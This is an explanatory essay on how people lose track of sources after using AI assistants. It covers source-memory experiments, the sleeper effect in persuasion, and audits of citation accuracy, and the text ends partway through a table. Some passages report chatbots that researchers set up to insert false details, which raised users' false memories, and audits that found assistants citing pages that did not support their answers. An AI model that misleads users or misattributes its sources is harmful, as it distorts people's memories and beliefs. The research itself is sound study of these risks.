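People remembered the sources of political stories comparatively well, perhaps because they think a source's bias matters more in politics. Among stories they reached through social media, they could name the outlet for 57% of political stories and 31% of celebrity stories. For stories from search and social media together, they could name it for 59% of opinion pieces, 42% of ordinary news articles and 27% of explainers, which answer a question or give background. Kalogeropoulos and Newman note that explainers from different outlets often have nearly identical headlines. An assistant's answer about what a wage law has done is essentially an explainer, so the 27% figure is probably the most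 relevant to Ruth.

Even that figure may be too high for Ruth. Everyone in the study had opened the story on the outlet's own site, with its logo and layout, and stayed for at least five seconds. Those who came from a search engine and read only the headline or a few lines could name the outlet 22% of the time. Ruth never opened the *Shift Ledger*, and no survey will prompt her with a list that includes it.

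People who came through search or social media were about 20 points better at remembering the route than the outlet. If the same holds for assistants, Ruth is more likely to remember that she asked a chatbot than whose claim it gave her.

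## What people remember about sources after using AI

Ruth may forget the chatbot as well. Experiments on memory for AI as a source are few and recent. In most of them, participants judge either whether a statement came from an AI or whether an idea was their own. These experiments therefore test memory for the chatbot but not for the outlet it drew on.

### Forgetting that it was an AI

Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, asked 101 German speakers to imagine researching for a pub quiz. Participants read short descriptions of six websites. Three sites carried AI-generated text, like ChatGPT, and three carried text written by people, like Wikipedia, but the researchers didn't draw attention to the difference. Participants then saw 84 trivia statements, each in a simplified screenshot of one of the sites, chosen at random. After an unrelated task, they took a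 surprise test that mixed the 84 statements with 42 new ones. For each statement, they either said it was new or picked the site where they had seen it.

Wrong answers can reveal partial memory of a source. Someone who forgets that a statement came from ChatGPT, but remembers that an AI wrote it, will pick another AI site and never Wikipedia. Someone who remembers nothing may also pick an AI site by luck. To tell the two apart, the researchers used a multinomial processing tree. This model sets out every route from what a person remembers to the answer they give, with a probability at each fork. Fitting the model means finding the probabilities that best reproduce the real answers.

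| Probability | AI-written sites | Human-written sites |
|---|---|---|
| D: recognising an old statement, or spotting a new one | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| c: remembering the exact site | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| d: otherwise remembering whether it was AI or human | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| b: guessing "old" when memory gives no answer | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| a: guessing an AI site when the kind of site is forgotten | 0.51 | 0.51 |

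For a statement from an AI-written site, the chance that someone calls it old is:

D + (1 − D) × b = 0.79 + 0.21 × 0.45 = 0.88

People can name the right site because they remember it or because they guess well. Once they have settled on a kind of site, a third of their guesses will be right, since there are three sites of each kind. The chance of calling the statement old and naming the right site therefore has two parts:

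Recognised: D × [c + (1 − c) × (d + (1 − d) × a) ÷ 3] = 0.79 × [0.01 + 0.99 × 0.51 ÷ 3] = 0.141

Not recognised: (1 − D) × b × a ÷ 3 = 0.21 × 0.45 × 0.51 ÷ 3 = 0.016

Together they come to 0.157. Dividing by 0.88 shows that people named the right site for about 18% of the statements they called old. Blind guessing among six sites would give 17%. Only about one in twenty of their correct answers came from remembering the site.

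The same calculation gives 22% for human-written sites. The estimate of 0.12 for remembering human authorship is significantly above zero, but both estimates of d have standard errors of 0.05 or more, so the study can't establish that people remember human authorship better than AI authorship.

Metzger and colleagues point out that participants may never have paid attention to the sites, in which case they had no source to forget. They also note that people often trust a text less when researchers draw attention to its AI authorship. People seem able to take AI authorship into account when somebody points it out, but they don't commit it to memory unprompted, so it doesn't make them cautious later.

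Ruth has some advantages over these participants. She opened the assistant herself and typed a question, which is more memorable than looking at a screenshot, and people tend to remember sources better for politics than for lighter subjects. The experiment also tested memory for only one of her two sources, the assistant, because the trivia didn't come from an outlet.

### Claiming the chatbot's ideas

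People can also confuse the assistant's contributions with their own. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) asked 184 people in the United States and Britain for five short ideas on each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans. Participants then wrote a sentence about each idea. They alternated between working alone and using a chatbot, so the chatbot helped with half of the ideas and half of the sentences. A week later they saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 that weren't theirs. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether they had thought of the idea alone or with AI, and then whether they had worded it alone or with AI.

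| Idea | Sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Alone | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| With chatbot | Alone | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Alone | With chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| With chatbot | With chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% |

The paper states its main results as odds, which make the drops look larger. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so 92.4% is about 12 to 1 and 37.7% is about 0.6 to 1. The odds fell by 95%, while the share of correct answers fell by 59%. For people's own ideas in the chatbot's words, the odds were 86% lower and the share of correct answers was just under a third lower.

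The 37.7% figure is still striking because it is below the 50% expected from a coin toss. When people had put the chatbot's idea into their own words, they usually remembered the idea as their own.

Mixed work may be harder to attribute partly because of how people guess. The test showed the sentence but not the idea, so someone unsure about the idea could assume it came from the same place as the wording. That guess is right when the chatbot helped with both or neither, but wrong when it helped with only one. This would explain why people did better when the chatbot had done everything than when it had done half, even if they remembered no more. The errors still matter for anyone who has to declare their use of AI. University of Bayreuth's *Bayreuth Study Reveals Memory Gaps Regarding AI-Generated Content* (2026) quotes Zindulka as arguing that universities can't expect students to do this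 from memory.

Participants rated their confidence at 80 out of 100 for the chatbot ideas they had written up themselves, and were about as confident in wrong answers as in right ones. At the end of the test, they overestimated their overall accuracy by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

Zindulka and colleagues also fitted a processing tree, simpler than the one for the websites, and estimated that people recognised 86% of their own material. Among recognised items, people remembered the source of 39% of the ideas and 62% of the sentences, and guessed the rest. When guessing, they attributed 57% of ideas to themselves and 60% of sentences to AI. This fits the source monitoring account, since an idea leaves few details in memory and feels like one's own thought, while a polished sentence sounds like a chatbot.

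The researchers present the tree as evidence that AI weakens source memory, but it gives only limited support because it uses the same probability of remembering the source for ideas with and without AI. The tree shows that source memory was poor overall. The evidence that AI made it worse comes from comparing the four ways of working.

None of this involved an outlet, and the authors say they didn't test summaries or searches. They expect memory to be worse with AI search, because people don't visit the different pages that would help them remember. Ruth's case comes closest to this when she puts the assistant's point into her own words, at lunch or in a post. She could come to feel that "Higher wages cost jobs in winter" was her own observation. A figure of 4,000 is harder to mistake for an original thought, though she might come to feel that she had always known it.

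### Taking looked-up knowledge for one's own

*People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (Ward, 2021) reports eight experiments on Google, with 1,917 participants. In the basic version, people answered ten general-knowledge questions with or without Google. Those who had used it were more confident in their own memory afterwards and expected to do better on a second test without it. *People attribute information they found online to their own memory* (Sanchez, 2022) reports that they did no better when they took that test.

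The effect disappeared when people had to write down an answer before searching. It also disappeared when the results took 25 seconds to arrive. In Texas McCombs' *We're Not as Smart as Google Makes Us Think We Are*, Ward attributes the effect to search being so quick that people never find out what they don't know.

Most of these experiments measured confidence, but the last one tested whether people remembered their sources. People answered 50 questions, some using Google and others using Wikipedia, which gave the same answers. For each of those questions and 20 new ones, they then said whether they had answered it from their own knowledge, from the internet, or not at all. The Google users were less accurate and more often credited themselves with what they had found online. Ward reasons that a Wikipedia page surrounds the answer with other material, which reminds people that they looked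 it up.

By that reasoning, an assistant should be closer to Google than to Wikipedia, because it gives the answer without the page. But people also phrase a question to it and read a reply, which might remind them that the knowledge isn't their own. The evidence on AI is mixed. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that people who received an AI's advice became more confident in the AI afterwards. The paper takes this as a sign that they gave the AI some of the credit instead of taking it all themselves.

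By contrast, Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes research in which ChatGPT users scored three points above a comparison population but overestimated their scores by four points. A second study with 452 people found the same. Robin Welsch, who worked on this research and on the Bayreuth study, suggests one reason for the overestimation in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. Participants usually had a single exchange with the AI and accepted the result, which may have given them little basis for judging their own contribution.

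These findings are compatible, since people can trust an assistant more and still take too much credit for the work they did with it. But both concern confidence or performance, not whether people could later say where a particular fact had come from. Ward's last experiment remains the more direct evidence on that question, though it concerns a search engine rather than an AI assistant.

### When an AI's claim joins the evidence

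People can also lose track of a source while they are still making a decision. In *When Hallucinations Travel* (2026), participants chose a medication after reading standard information about it and a reply from an AI. The researchers varied the seriousness of the false claims in the reply. In the first study, with 295 people, the more serious falsehoods changed how participants understood one of the risks and how they weighed the speed and duration of a drug's effect. Participants also became more confused about where information had come from, especially when the reply included an invented causal mechanism.

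In the second study, 242 people explained their decisions aloud. When the falsehoods were more serious, participants used more of the AI's material in their explanations, relied less on the original information, and were less critical. They also reasoned less about sources when they recalled the exchange. The effects on what they later passed on and how they looked back on the decision were more limited.

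A causal mechanism is easy to absorb because it connects facts that people already know. Once someone has used it to explain her choice, it becomes part of her own reasoning, and the details that showed it came from the AI may matter less to her. Ruth could likewise reason that higher wages raise costs, so restaurants let people go. The 4,000 jobs would then seem to confirm something she had worked out herself.

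The limited effect on later transmission is mildly reassuring about her lunch, though a short, accurate number may be easier to pass on than a false account of how a drug works. People in these studies confused an AI with a set of reference information, so the results bear on whether people remember the assistant but don't show whether they would remember an outlet it had relied on.

People can also credit a document with something that only the assistant told them. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) gave 180 people an article to read. Some then read an AI summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot, and half of the summaries and chatbots mixed in false details. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* reports that participants answered 15 questions about whether particular points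 had appeared in the article, and that five of those points were misinformation. People who read the misleading summary formed more false memories than people who used no AI, and those who talked to the misleading chatbot formed even more.

This experiment is closer to Ruth's case than the others, because its two sources are an assistant and the text the assistant describes. The mistake is the reverse of laundering, since people attribute the assistant's words to the article. If Ruth did open the *Shift Ledger*, she might later be sure that it said something the assistant had added. But the experiment used one article and tested people immediately, so it doesn't show how the confusion develops over a month.

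The same danger exists for events people have witnessed. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), 200 people watched a video of a crime and then answered questions, five of them misleading. When tested immediately afterward, those who had talked to a chatbot based on a language model had more than three times as many false memories as the control group. In both experiments the researchers had set up the chatbot to mislead, so the results show that an assistant can distort memory, but they don't measure how often ordinary ones do.

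### The outlet behind the answer

None of these experiments gave people an assistant's answer drawn from a named partisan outlet and later asked them to name the outlet. No published study appears to have done so.

*Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which people read summaries of historical events written by an AI or by humans. Some of the AI summaries had a political slant. People who read the AI summaries remembered more facts, but they were asked only about the events, not about who had described them. If AI summaries improve memory for facts but not for sources, they would widen the gap between item memory and source memory.

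In the Bayreuth experiment, people recognised 97.6% of the solutions they had produced alone and 87.9% of those where the chatbot helped with both steps. The chatbot there replaced the participants' own effort, and people remember what they have produced themselves unusually well. In the history experiments the AI only replaced another writer, so the findings need not conflict.

Kalogeropoulos and Newman's British browsing study is still the best guide to how well people remember both sources. When people reached a story through Facebook, 70% remembered the platform and 44% remembered the outlet. For Twitter, the figures were 60% and 55%. Twitter's users were more interested in news, which probably helped them notice who had published a story.

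The study doesn't report how many people remembered both. For search engines, where 57% remembered the route and 37% the outlet, a rough calculation is possible if the two memories are independent:

- both: 0.57 × 0.37 = 21%
- only the search engine: 0.57 × 0.63 = 36%
- only the outlet: 0.43 × 0.37 = 16%
- neither: 0.43 × 0.63 = 27%

They probably aren't independent, because someone who pays attention will tend to remember both and someone who doesn't will tend to remember neither. The first and last figures are therefore probably too low. On these numbers, more than a quarter of people would remember the claim but not where they read it within two days.

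An assistant's answer drops the outlet's styling, which seems to have mattered a good deal in this study. For stories they reached from social media, readers correctly named *The Guardian* 69% of the time and the *Daily Mirror* 27%. Kalogeropoulos and Newman attribute part of such differences to presentation, such as the *Guardian*'s habit of printing its logo on the pictures it posted. People who named the wrong outlet most often named the BBC. If chatbot users made the same mistake, they would credit some lobbies' claims to a trusted broadcaster.

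The processing tree for websites could be extended to measure memory for both the assistant and the outlet. Participants would use two assistants that name the outlets behind their answers. A month later, they would say which assistant and which outlet each claim came from. The model would need separate probabilities for remembering the outlet, remembering only its political side, and guessing the side from the claim. To separate the last two, researchers would have to attribute each claim to a business site for some participants and a union site for others. They would also have to test some people immediately after reading to check how many noticed the outlet's name.

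## The sleeper effect: when a discounted message gains force

If Ruth learns that restaurant owners pay for the *Shift Ledger*, she may doubt the 4,000 jobs figure at first, but a month later she may remember the number and no longer doubt it. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect, in which a message that people discounted at first becomes more persuasive over time. Whatever made them discount it, such as an untrustworthy source or a note saying that the message is false, is called a discounting cue.

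Researchers named the sleeper effect in the 1940s and nearly gave up on it in the 1970s. They have since learned how to produce it, but only under strict conditions, and an assistant's answer often does not meet all of them.

### Army films and a run of failures

The effect first appeared in wartime research on American soldiers. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) describes how Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield measured soldiers' opinions either five days or nine weeks after showing them an army propaganda film. The difference between soldiers who had seen the film and those who hadn't was larger after nine weeks, even though persuasion normally fades. Hovland's team suggested four explanations, and the one that caught on was that people forget where they learned something sooner than they forget what they learned.

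The film study couldn't test this, because it didn't compare a trusted source with a distrusted one. Hovland and Weiss (1951) made that comparison with articles about antihistamines, atomic submarines, a steel shortage and the future of cinemas. At first people agreed more with the articles from trustworthy sources. Over time that agreement faded, while agreement with the untrustworthy sources held steady or rose slightly. Most participants could still name the source when asked, so Hovland and Weiss concluded that people had stopped connecting the source with the message rather than forgotten it.

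If so, a reminder of the source should bring the doubt back. Kelman and Hovland (1953) gave some people this reminder just before measuring their opinions again. Kumkale and Albarracín calculated that agreement with the untrustworthy source then fell by 0.21 standard deviations among people who were reminded and rose by 0.11 among those who were not. Hovland and Weiss would have predicted the direction of these changes, though neither is clearly different from zero.

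Small, uncertain rises of this kind were typical, and many later experiments found none. *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) lists the failures. Thomas Cook reviewed 13 experiments in 1971 and found little sign of a real increase. Capon and Hulbert (1973), in another review, advised researchers to conclude that the effect didn't exist. Gillig and Greenwald (1974) ran seven tests with 656 people and found no increase.

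### A rise or a narrowing gap

Most of these experiments found a relative sleeper effect, in which the gap between a trusted and a distrusted source shrinks over time but neither message becomes more persuasive. Suppose the trusted source moves opinion by 10 points and the distrusted one by 4, and six weeks later both effects stand at 4. In an absolute sleeper effect, the distrusted message itself becomes more persuasive, say from 4 points to 7.

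An absolute effect must also meet two conditions. The rise in agreement must be larger than any change among people who never saw the message, since opinions can drift for other reasons. And readers' agreement mustn't start out lower than that group's. A message from a hated source can push readers away from its conclusion, and when their irritation wears off they return to their original opinion, which looks like delayed persuasion.

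A relative effect would be enough to cause Ruth trouble. If a lobby's claim ends up as convincing as one from a disinterested economist, knowing who made it helped her for only a few weeks. But only an absolute effect would support the more alarming idea that propaganda keeps getting more persuasive after people have seen through it.

### Making the effect appear

Gruder and colleagues (1978) argued that the failed experiments hadn't met the conditions the effect requires. They reasoned that persuasion can rise later only if the message is persuasive by itself and the cue cancels that persuasion completely. People must then separate the message from the cue in memory while the message still has some force.

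They had students read an article against the four-day working week and underline its main points. Afterwards came a note declaring the article false. The students rated the source's trustworthiness before giving their own opinion. In some versions the article also ended with bossy phrases, such as "any intelligent person has no choice but to believe", to make readers resist it. Kumkale and Albarracín give the results in standard deviations:

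| Message and cue | Persuasion at first | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: four-day week, note | −0.01 | +0.44 |
| Experiment 1: turning at red lights, note | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Experiment 2: note calling the conclusion false | 0.40 | +0.05 |
| Experiment 2: bossy phrases | 0.34 | +0.17 |
| Experiment 2: note restating the conclusion and rejecting it | 0.15 | +0.23 |
| Experiment 2: bossy phrases and restating note | −0.02 | +0.39 |
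| Experiment 2: bossy phrases and plain note | 0.07 | +0.44 |

The largest rises came where the cue had at first removed nearly all the persuasion, as Gruder and colleagues expected. Part of this pattern may be arithmetic, however, because the first measurement is used to calculate both the initial persuasion and the later rise. A group that happens to score low at the start will tend to show a bigger rise even if its doubts haven't faded.

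Pratkanis and colleagues then ran 16 computer-based experiments with 478 people. Participants read dozens of short messages, such as a favourable report on a television set that came either from its manufacturer or from the magazine *Consumer Reports*. They gave their opinion either immediately or after a number of other screens, so even the longest delay was under an hour. The first four experiments named the source just before each message, and they produced only a narrowing gap between the effects of more and less credible sources.

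The researchers next tried naming the source after the message. One experiment showed a clear rise, but a near copy of it did not. Later they asked people to write down the best argument in each message and to rate the source as soon as they learned who it was, which helped a little. Across the 16 experiments, 5 of 26 tests showed a significant rise, and the cue came last in 4 of those 5. When the cue came last, the average effect was 0.065 standard deviations, below the 0.2 that researchers usually call small. It was about zero when the cue came before or beside the message.

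A seventeenth experiment repeated Gruder's with the same article, and the researchers telephoned 294 students six weeks later. Students who had read the editor's note after the full article began with opinions close to those of students who had seen no article, and their opinions then rose by 0.30. Opinions didn't rise among students who had read the note first. Only 8.4% of the students could say what was in the note.

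These experiments show that the effect exists but depended heavily on favorable conditions. The strong results come from one article about working hours, which may suit the effect unusually well. Gruder's other article, on traffic lights, produced no rise.

### Why the doubt might fade first

Hovland first proposed that people forget the source and so stop doubting the claim. He later proposed dissociation, in which people may still remember the source if asked, but it no longer comes to mind along with the claim.

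Pratkanis and colleagues objected that dissociation doesn't explain why the order of the message and the cue should matter. If the link between a claim and its source weakens by itself, it ought to weaken whichever came first. They proposed another explanation, called differential decay, in which the message and the cue behave like two opposing arguments, each losing influence at its own rate. Earlier research on opposing messages had found that the influence of the first can outlast that of the second. A reader may then remember both the article and the warning, but the warning now has little effect on her opinion.

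A simple formula shows how two fading influences can add up to a rise:

A(t) = M × 2^(−t/m) − C × 2^(−t/c)

A(t) is the net persuasion after t weeks, M is the initial strength of the message, and C is the initial strength of the discount. The strength of the message halves every m weeks, and that of the discount halves every c weeks. In an invented example, M is 10, C is 8, m is 6 and c is 2.

| Weeks | Message | Discount | Net persuasion |
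|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 7.9 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| 12 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 2.4 |

The message's influence and the discount both shrink the whole time. Net persuasion more than doubles in the first month because the discount shrinks faster, then falls because little of the message's influence is left. An experimenter who measured only at the start and at twelve weeks would see almost no change.

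Under this formula, a weak cue produces no rise. Net persuasion goes up at the start only if the discount loses strength faster than the message, so C ÷ c must be larger than M ÷ m. With these half-lives, the discount has to begin at more than a third of the message's strength. If C were 3 instead of 8, net persuasion would start at 7.0 and fall to about 5.6 by the fourth week. If the two half-lives were equal, persuasion would only fall.

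It's hard to tell from the data which explanation is right. In the 11 sets of results Kumkale and Albarracín found that reported how many people remembered the cue, the rise was larger where fewer did. That fits forgetting and dissociation, but it can also fit differential decay. Failing a recall test also doesn't show that the memory has gone, because the person may still recognise the cue.

### Seventy-two sets of results

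Kumkale and Albarracín's meta-analysis, which combines 72 sets of results from 24 reports, is the best summary of this research up to 2003. The average changes between the first and the later measurement, in standard deviations, were:

| What people received | Change over time |
|---|---|
| Message with a trusted source or similar cue | −0.21 |
| Message with no cue | −0.11 |
| Message with a discounting cue | +0.08 |
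| No message | +0.08 |

People who had a reason to discount the message moved slightly towards it, but people who had never seen it moved just as far. On average, then, distrusted sources gained influence only relative to trusted ones, which lost their advantage.

The rise varied a good deal around this average. When the cue came after the message and the audience was able and motivated to think about the message, the rise was about 0.25, significantly more than the drift. The figure was similar whether the researchers judged ability and motivation by repetition of the message (0.24), by how much the issue affected the audience (0.26) or by how much people already knew about it (0.25). When the cue came last but the audience was less able or motivated, the rise was between 0.05 and 0.11. When the cue came first, there was essentially no rise, even in able and motivated audiences.

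The sleeper effect depends on attention because an argument keeps some of its force for weeks if the reader has thought about it. If a warning comes at the end, she may simply mark the whole message as unreliable, and that quick judgement fades sooner. The effect therefore requires a reader who thinks hard about the message but not very hard about its source.

The kind of cue also mattered. Notes declaring the message false produced an average rise of 0.22, compared with 0.02 for untrustworthy sources. Some of the gap arises because the notes always came last, but even when the untrustworthy source came last, the rise was only 0.09, with a margin of error that includes zero. Learning that restaurant owners paid for an article is much more like learning that its source is untrustworthy than like reading "this article is false". The strongest evidence for the sleeper effect therefore comes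 from a kind of cue that Ruth is unlikely to get from a link.

The typical experiment had only 27 people in the group that received the discounting cue, too few to detect a small effect reliably, and most participants were students. Longer delays didn't produce larger or smaller rises in persuasion. The formula predicts that persuasion climbs and then falls over time, but most of the delays may have been too short, or too similar, to show this pattern.

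### Trusted speakers with weak arguments

The sleeper effect can also occur when a credible speaker makes a weak argument. In *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators* (Albarracín, Kumkale and Poyner-Del Vento, 2017), people discount the message at first because its argument is weak, but later remember the speaker's good reputation.

The first experiment used advertisements for an invented student party. Some of the 215 participants read strong proposals, such as financial support for good students, from unimpressive candidates. Others read weak proposals, such as cameras in the registrar's office so that students could check the queue from home, from experienced candidates. After everyone had given an opinion, half answered questions about the candidates and half about the proposals. They all rated the party again 45 minutes later, on a scale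 from −5 to +5.

| What people read | Change after thinking about the proposals | Change after thinking about the candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Strong proposals, unimpressive candidates | +0.55 | −0.53 |
| Weak proposals, experienced candidates | −0.26 | +0.40 |

Opinion moved towards whatever people had been thinking about. A second experiment gave broadly similar results, which participants' recall of the arguments and the candidates appeared to explain. In a third, Turkish students read a professor's weak arguments for joining the European Union. A week later, support had risen by 0.44 points among those who had first rated the professor's expertise and trustworthiness, and had hardly changed among those who hadn't. The rise is less convincing evidence of a sleeper effect because the weak arguments hadn't fully cancelled the professor's influence at the start.

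These results suggest that the sleeper effect reflects how people rebuild an opinion from whatever comes to mind, which can leave out either the source or the argument, more than a special weakness in memory for sources. Albarracín and colleagues also went back to the meta-analysis and found a small rise (0.13) where the description of the source had been brief and none where it had been long. An assistant that identifies a source only by a site name in a small link gives about the briefest description possible.

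Many people trust assistants, so this reversed effect may be more relevant here. Ruth might notice that the six months after September include the winter, and think the argument about 4,000 jobs is weak. If she later remembers that a reliable assistant told her the claim, but not the flaw, the claim could become more persuasive to her because of its source.

### Later tests

The largest recent test of the effect used sensational headlines. *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief* (Petrova, 2025) describes five experiments in China by Xiaoyu Zhou and colleagues, who reasoned that readers take an opening such as "Shocking!" as a sign of poor journalism. In the first, 503 people rated headlines such as "Smoking may bring lower back pain" with or without such an opening, which made the headlines less believable. Fifty-four days later, they rated the headlines again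 without the opening, and their belief in the ones they had doubted had risen. Belief also rebounded after two weeks in the other experiments, and the average rebound was medium-sized.

In one of them, the researchers reminded some people of the sensational opening before the second rating, and belief rebounded anyway. Kelman and Hovland's reminder seemed to have the opposite effect. If people still discounted a claim whenever they thought of the cue, a reminder should have restored the doubt, so this result fits differential decay better than forgetting or dissociation. But "Shocking!" is a mild reason for doubt, and readers who have had time to consider a sensible claim about smoking may reasonably decide to disregard it. All the headlines were true, so the rebound partly corrected the initial doubt.

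That experiment was also an exception to the usual rule about order, since the cue came at the start of the headline. Unlike a warning before a long article, a single word right before a short claim may not give readers time to become defensive.

Riffat's master's thesis, *Reviving the Sleeper Effect* (2024), used a design closer to the classic one but did not find the effect. It varied the order, the credibility of the cue and the number of readings among 200 online participants, and measured their attitudes again after a week. Riffat attributes the lack of any change over time to how the attitude scores were standardised, so the result is weak evidence against the effect.

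Advertising is a commercial parallel to lobbying. In *Source memory for advertisements*, people rated product claims labelled either as advertising or as the result of independent testing. The advertising label lowered credibility considerably at first, but much less at a later test. Ratings fell overall between the two tests, however, which suggests a narrowing gap between the two kinds of claim more than a rise in the credibility of advertising claims. In politics, *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* found that warnings on fake news helped only briefly before partisan bias returned.

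### When it could happen with an assistant

An assistant that never shows where a claim came from can't cause a sleeper effect, because Ruth has no discount that could fade. In the formula C is zero, and net persuasion starts at 10.0, drops to 6.3 after four weeks and reaches 2.5 after twelve. The reader who saw the source and lost the doubt went from 2.0 to 4.3 to 2.4, so she was less persuaded than Ruth at every point. Hiding the origin therefore helps a lobby more than having readers forget it, and most of the benefit comes on the first day.

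The word "critics" in Ruth's answer probably makes the claim only slightly less persuasive. If C is 2, net persuasion would start at 8.0 and decline.

The classic conditions are met more closely when Ruth discovers the source after reading the answer. She might open the link at the end of the sentence or ask the assistant who is behind the figure, and start to doubt the claim only after she has taken it in.

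She is still not the ideal subject, because she has read the claim only once, knows little about wages and has no job at stake. A waiter in the same state who follows the argument closely and asks the same question would be more likely to show the full effect. The people most at risk are those who care enough to read carefully and then check the source, although checking also makes them doubt the claim at first.

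Naming the restaurant owners at the start of the sentence might help. *The continued influence effect and situation models* proposes that a source people learn about early shapes their picture of events, while one they learn about late remains a separate memory whose influence fades. The meta-analysis supports the idea that an early cue prevents the later rise in persuasion, but it also suggests a drawback. People were initially more persuaded when the cue came first, or came last with a less attentive audience (0.29), than when it came last and they were attentive (0.11). Adding the later rise of about 0.25 to the second figure gives 0.36, so the two might end up fairly close. This sum is rough because the figures come from different sets of experiments.

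People can discount a message because it comes from an AI assistant. Labeling a message as AI-written is unlikely to produce a sleeper effect, since *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* found that the label didn't weaken the message to begin with. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that telling people a chatbot intends to persuade them does reduce its influence immediately, and that discount might fade. The persuasion might also fade, since most of the AI's effect had gone within months when Hackenburg and colleagues followed up conversations that had carried no such warning.

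No known study directly tests the sleeper effect with an AI assistant. The nearest is *Durable attitude change using active processing*, in which people discussed free trade or a legal market in kidneys with a GPT-3.5 chatbot and gave their opinions again after one, seven and eighteen weeks. Most of the changes lasted a week, but by the seventh week only arguments told as stories still had an effect. The study measured how long persuasion lasts, not whether a discounted message recovers. People who vividly remembered talking to the AI had moved further towards its view, while remembering the argument accurately made no difference, a pattern that resembles the work on trusted speakers.

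*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* gave some readers a warning about AI before a misleading article and others a disclaimer after it. A study with the same difference in timing, but with a named lobby in place of the AI and opinions measured again a month later, would come close to Ruth's situation.

Even that would leave out repetition, which happens to most political claims. Albarracín and colleagues point out that this research usually follows a single message in isolation, whereas people outside the laboratory keep seeing the same messages. Suppose Ruth sees the figure of 4,000 jobs again in the fourth week, in a post that doesn't mention the restaurant owners. In the formula, that could restore the message to its full strength of 10 while the discount has shrunk to 2. Net persuasion would be 8.0, almost twice as high as the sleeper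 effect alone could have taken it.

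## Citations: whether users see, trust and check them

Ruth can discount the figure of 4,000 jobs only if she learns who picked it, and an assistant would usually tell her with a citation. Suppose the sentence about the jobs ends with a small link to the *Shift Ledger*. Five things have to go right before that link shows her where the claim came from.

1. The link leads to the page the claim came from.
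2. The page supports the sentence.
3. Ruth notices the link.
4. She opens it, or recognises the outlet from its name.
5. What she learns changes how much weight she gives the number.

The company behind the assistant controls the first two steps and decides how prominent the link is. The rest depends mostly on Ruth. If any step fails, she is no better off than without a citation, and may be slightly worse off, because an unopened link can still make the answer look well researched.

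### Does the page support the sentence?

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, is one of the largest audits of AI assistants' answers to news questions. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists assessed 2,709 answers and found significant sourcing problems in 31%. That category covers statements the cited page doesn't support, answers with no sources, and wrong or uncheckable claims about where information came from.

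Results varied widely between products. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, ChatGPT in 24%, and Copilot and Perplexity in 15% each. Without Gemini, the average would be about 18%. These are percentages of answers, and an answer can contain several links, so any one link is probably less likely to fail.

The test was a little unusual because each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its own material where possible, which may have led them to credit a broadcaster they hadn't drawn on. Public broadcasters also have a stake in the result, since they want AI companies to link to them more prominently. But their journalists know their own output well, so they are good judges of whether an assistant has misrepresented it.

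The BBC had run a similar test a few months earlier. Between the two rounds, the share of its answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37%. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 figures. The companies have replaced their models since those tests, so the figures are a poor guide to how accurate citations are now.

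### Does it lead to the origin?

A page can support a sentence without being the place where the claim began. EBU gives the example of Gemini's answer to a question about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Gemini attributed one claim to a Wikipedia page. Wikipedia attributed it to "some media outlets" and gave a reference to an article in *Le Monde*, which was behind a paywall. The trail ended there. In the same answer, a link that was supposed to lead to Radio France led to a video from *The Telegraph*, which contained none of the information. (The Radio France item was a satirical sketch.)

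If a local newspaper had copied the 4,000 jobs figure, an assistant could cite the newspaper accurately without mentioning the restaurant owners. An audit that checks only whether the cited page supports the assistant's sentence would count that citation as a success.

A claim's origin can also be lost when a system writes the answer first and looks for sources afterwards. For an experiment in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) built a system that cut an answer from GPT-4 to three sentences, searched Google for the shortened text and attached the top results as citations. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, describe a related feature in Google's chatbot, which highlighted statements in different colours to help users see whether evidence online supported or conflicted with them.

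A link found after the answer is written shows only that someone else has made the same statement, not where the model got it. Suppose the model learned the jobs figure from the *Shift Ledger* and the search finds a business daily that repeated it. The answer would cite the daily, a more respectable source than the one the model learned from. Ruth couldn't tell this citation from one to a page the assistant had read before writing.

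Pages can also shape an answer without appearing in its list of sources. Outsiders can't easily measure this because they see only the list, but they can count the answers that have no list. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity with 712 questions that people had really asked. Of the 2,848 answers, 8.8% cited nothing. The share was 5.7% for politics and 11.6% for health.

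A cited page may have contributed very little to the answer. In *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, Zhang, He and Yao (2026) scored cited pages from 0 to 1 for their apparent influence on the answer. A page scores higher if the answer refers to it early, often and in several paragraphs, and if the two share a lot of wording.

| Platform | Average citations per question | Average influence of a cited page |
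|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 6.9 | 0.27 |
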